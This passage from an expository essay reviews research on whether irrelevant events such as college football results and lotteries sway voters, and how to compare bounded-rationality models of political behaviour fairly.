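Many findings about disasters are open to this second reading. *Do Natural Disasters Affect Voting Behavior?*, a study of floods in Croatia, cites research on India in which governing coalitions lost 3.25 points when rainfall was one standard deviation away from the ideal level. Officials don't control the rain, but farmers can see how well officials organise relief. According to IFLScience, Wilson authorised deploying the Coast Guard in response to the sharks, so voters may have been judging that response too.

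### Football and the vote

College football is a better test, since voters learn nothing about a senator from the result of a game. Healy, Malhotra and Mo (2010), in *Irrelevant events affect voters' evaluations of government performance*, found that when a local college team won in the ten days before an election, the incumbent gained 1.61 percentage points of the vote. The effect was larger where teams had stronger support.

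Places with good teams may differ politically from places with bad ones, so Healy and colleagues used betting odds to isolate unexpected results. If bookmakers gave a team an 80 percent chance of winning, a win is a small surprise and a loss is a big one. A county's politics should not predict whether its team does better or worse than the odds implied. They also surveyed people during a 2009 basketball tournament and found that unexpected wins and losses affected approval of the president. The effect shrank when the survey made people more aware of the reasons for their mood. These findings fit a model in which boundedly rational voters treat their mood as evidence about the government.

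In *Irrelevant Events like College Football Games Do Not Likely Influence Elections* (2015), Anthony Fowler and Pablo Montagnes checked what else should be true if college football games did influence elections. The effect should be stronger in places that care more about college football, in the team's home county than in the rest of the state, and when the incumbent is running again. Professional football, which is more popular, should also have an effect. They found none of these patterns and concluded that the original result was probably a fluke.

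Healy and colleagues, in *Determining false positives requires considering the totality of evidence*, objected that this ignored both the basketball survey and the betting odds. For the result to be a fluke, they argued, chance would have had to produce it twice, once in the estimate from teams' overall results and once in the estimate from unexpected results. Fowler and Montagnes answered that the two estimates are not independent, because they use the same votes. If incumbents happened to do well in counties with winning teams, both estimates would be too high.

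New elections should settle such a dispute better than old ones. Matthew Graham, Gregory Huber, Malhotra and Mo added more recent data and declared their methods in advance. Their estimates were weaker than the original but mostly in the same direction, and they considered the evidence broadly supportive of the original finding. But most of their data came from the original study. If 1,000 old observations show an effect of 1.61 points and 400 new ones show none, the pooled estimate is still 1.15 points. Fowler and Montagnes looked only at the elections from 2007 to 2016 and found that most of the estimates were in the opposite direction from the original.

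Graham and colleagues objected that the elections of 1980 to 1984 should also count as new, because the 2010 study had not used betting odds for those years. Fowler and Montagnes have the better argument here, because the original study included the votes from those years, and Graham and colleagues' own research plan had described the years as part of the earlier sample. Graham and colleagues agree that the case for the effect is weaker than it once seemed, but think Fowler and Montagnes overstate how much weaker it is.

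Experiments have had mixed results as well. *The Political Relevance of Irrelevant Events* (Busby, Druckman and Fredendall, 2017) found that the result of a college football game can influence approval of the president. A follow-up by Busby and Druckman in the same year only partly replicated this, finding an effect on just a few of the outcomes they measured.

Gelman (2022), in *Update on estimates of effects of college football games on election outcomes*, doubts that the effect is exactly zero but expects it to be small, variable and too unpredictable to show up in an average. He also argues that large effects of this kind should be distrusted in general because there cannot be many of them. A gap of 1.6 points between a win and a loss means a shift of 0.8 points up or down. If fifty unrelated events, from football to the weather, each moved a county's vote that much, they would add up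 to a typical random swing of almost 6 points at every election, and no researcher could pick out the contribution of football.

The weak football effect reflects well on voters, but it is not evidence that they are fully rational. A voter who always supports the same party, and has never asked what it does in office, also ignores football, because she ignores everything else.

### Judging four years by the last one

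Laboratory elections can rule out the possibility that voters are learning about an incumbent from a seemingly irrelevant event. Huber, Seth Hill and Gabriel Lenz (2012) had participants decide whether to keep or replace an "allocator" who paid them money over a series of rounds. Participants' winnings or losses in an unrelated lottery influenced whether they kept him. They also gave too much weight to his recent payments, particularly when a message encouraged them to. A fully rational voter would learn nothing about the allocator from the lottery, so its effect is cleaner evidence of a mental limit than voters' reactions to floods or shark attacks.

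Voters also give more weight to recent performance in real elections, where growth in the election year affects American presidents' results far more than growth over the whole term. A fully rational voter might do this deliberately if she thought the last year revealed most about the next four. Healy and Lenz (2014), in *Substituting the End for the Whole*, found that people intend to judge presidents on the whole term but use the last year because it is easier to recall or look up. When participants were given the cumulative figure, they stopped emphasizing the last year.

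The boundedly rational explanation does better than its rival here because it identifies a particular shortcut, explains why people use it, and predicts when they will stop. People may misreport their intentions, but the change in their behaviour does not depend on what they said.

### What a fair comparison needs

Adding a free parameter, a number researchers adjust to fit the data, never makes a model fit past data worse. Levine and Palfrey set the costs and rewards in their laboratory elections, so the Nash equilibrium predicted turnout with no free parameters. Quantal response equilibrium adds one, *λ*, and includes the Nash equilibrium as a special case, so it could not have fitted worse. It matters more how much better it fits, and whether a *λ* estimated from elections with nine and 27 voters predicts turnout among 51.

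Merlo and Palfrey's hidden-cost test was close to a fair comparison of four explanations of turnout. In game theory, James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown (2017) estimated several behavioural models on part of the data from ten earlier collections of experiments, then scored them on the rest. The model that usually predicted best combined two limits on players, a small number of reasoning steps and quantal response. The experiments used unfamiliar two-player games without repetition, which are closer to a sudden crisis than to a yearly budget negotiation.

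Even prediction of new data needs a scale, because nobody can predict individual behaviour perfectly. Drew Fudenberg, Jon Kleinberg, Annie Liang and Sendhil Mullainathan (2022) proposed a measure that they call completeness:

completeness = (baseline error − model's error) ÷ (baseline error − lowest possible error)

The baseline is a naive guess, and the lowest possible error is that of the best prediction anyone could make from the same facts. Suppose researchers know citizens' ages, incomes and distance from the polling station. Guessing that everyone has a 50 percent chance of voting gives an average squared error of 0.25. The best possible prediction from these facts gives 0.15, and a model of turnout gives 0.17. The model removes only about a third of the total error (0.08 out of 0.25), but its completeness is 80 percent because it removes 0.08 of the 0.10 that could be removed using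 these facts. Most of its remaining error depends on things that nobody recorded. Estimating the lowest possible error takes a lot of data and often machine learning.

A model can be highly complete because it would fit any data. Counting parameters does not fully guard against this. A wave with an adjustable frequency has one parameter, but if it oscillates fast enough it can pass close to almost any set of points between its top and its bottom. In *How Flexible Is That Functional Form?*, Fudenberg, Wayne Gao and Liang therefore measure how restrictive a model is. They generate many artificial data sets that obey only basic rules, such as that people prefer more money to less, and fit the model to each. If the model fits invented behaviour about as well as real behaviour, its success with the real data means little. They found that some economic models with only a few parameters are very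 flexible.

Selten had suggested a simpler version of this idea, which suits theories that predict a range of outcomes. From the share of observed cases that fall inside the predicted range, he subtracted the share of all possible outcomes that the range covers. With invented figures:

| Theory | Observed cases inside its range | Possible outcomes inside its range | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 40% | 2% | 38 |
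| Moderate | 80% | 15% | 65 |
| Loose | 99% | 95% | 4 |

The loose theory is almost never wrong, but it is nearly worthless. The narrow theory is much more informative, even though it is wrong more often than not. Fully rational models often resemble the narrow theory, and verbal accounts of bounded rationality often resemble the loose one. A comparison that only counts errors therefore favours the verbal accounts, while one that only rewards precision favours the fully rational models.

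Among the political applications, the logit model of juries compares well with the fully rational model, because one extra parameter corrects a prediction that the Nash equilibrium gets backwards. The learning models of turnout do less well, because their predictions depend heavily on a detail of the learning rule. Models in which parties search for platforms mainly predict centrist platforms, and models of limited attention to budgets mainly predict fat-tailed distributions of budget changes. Rival models make the same predictions, so neither finding favours the bounded rationality models.
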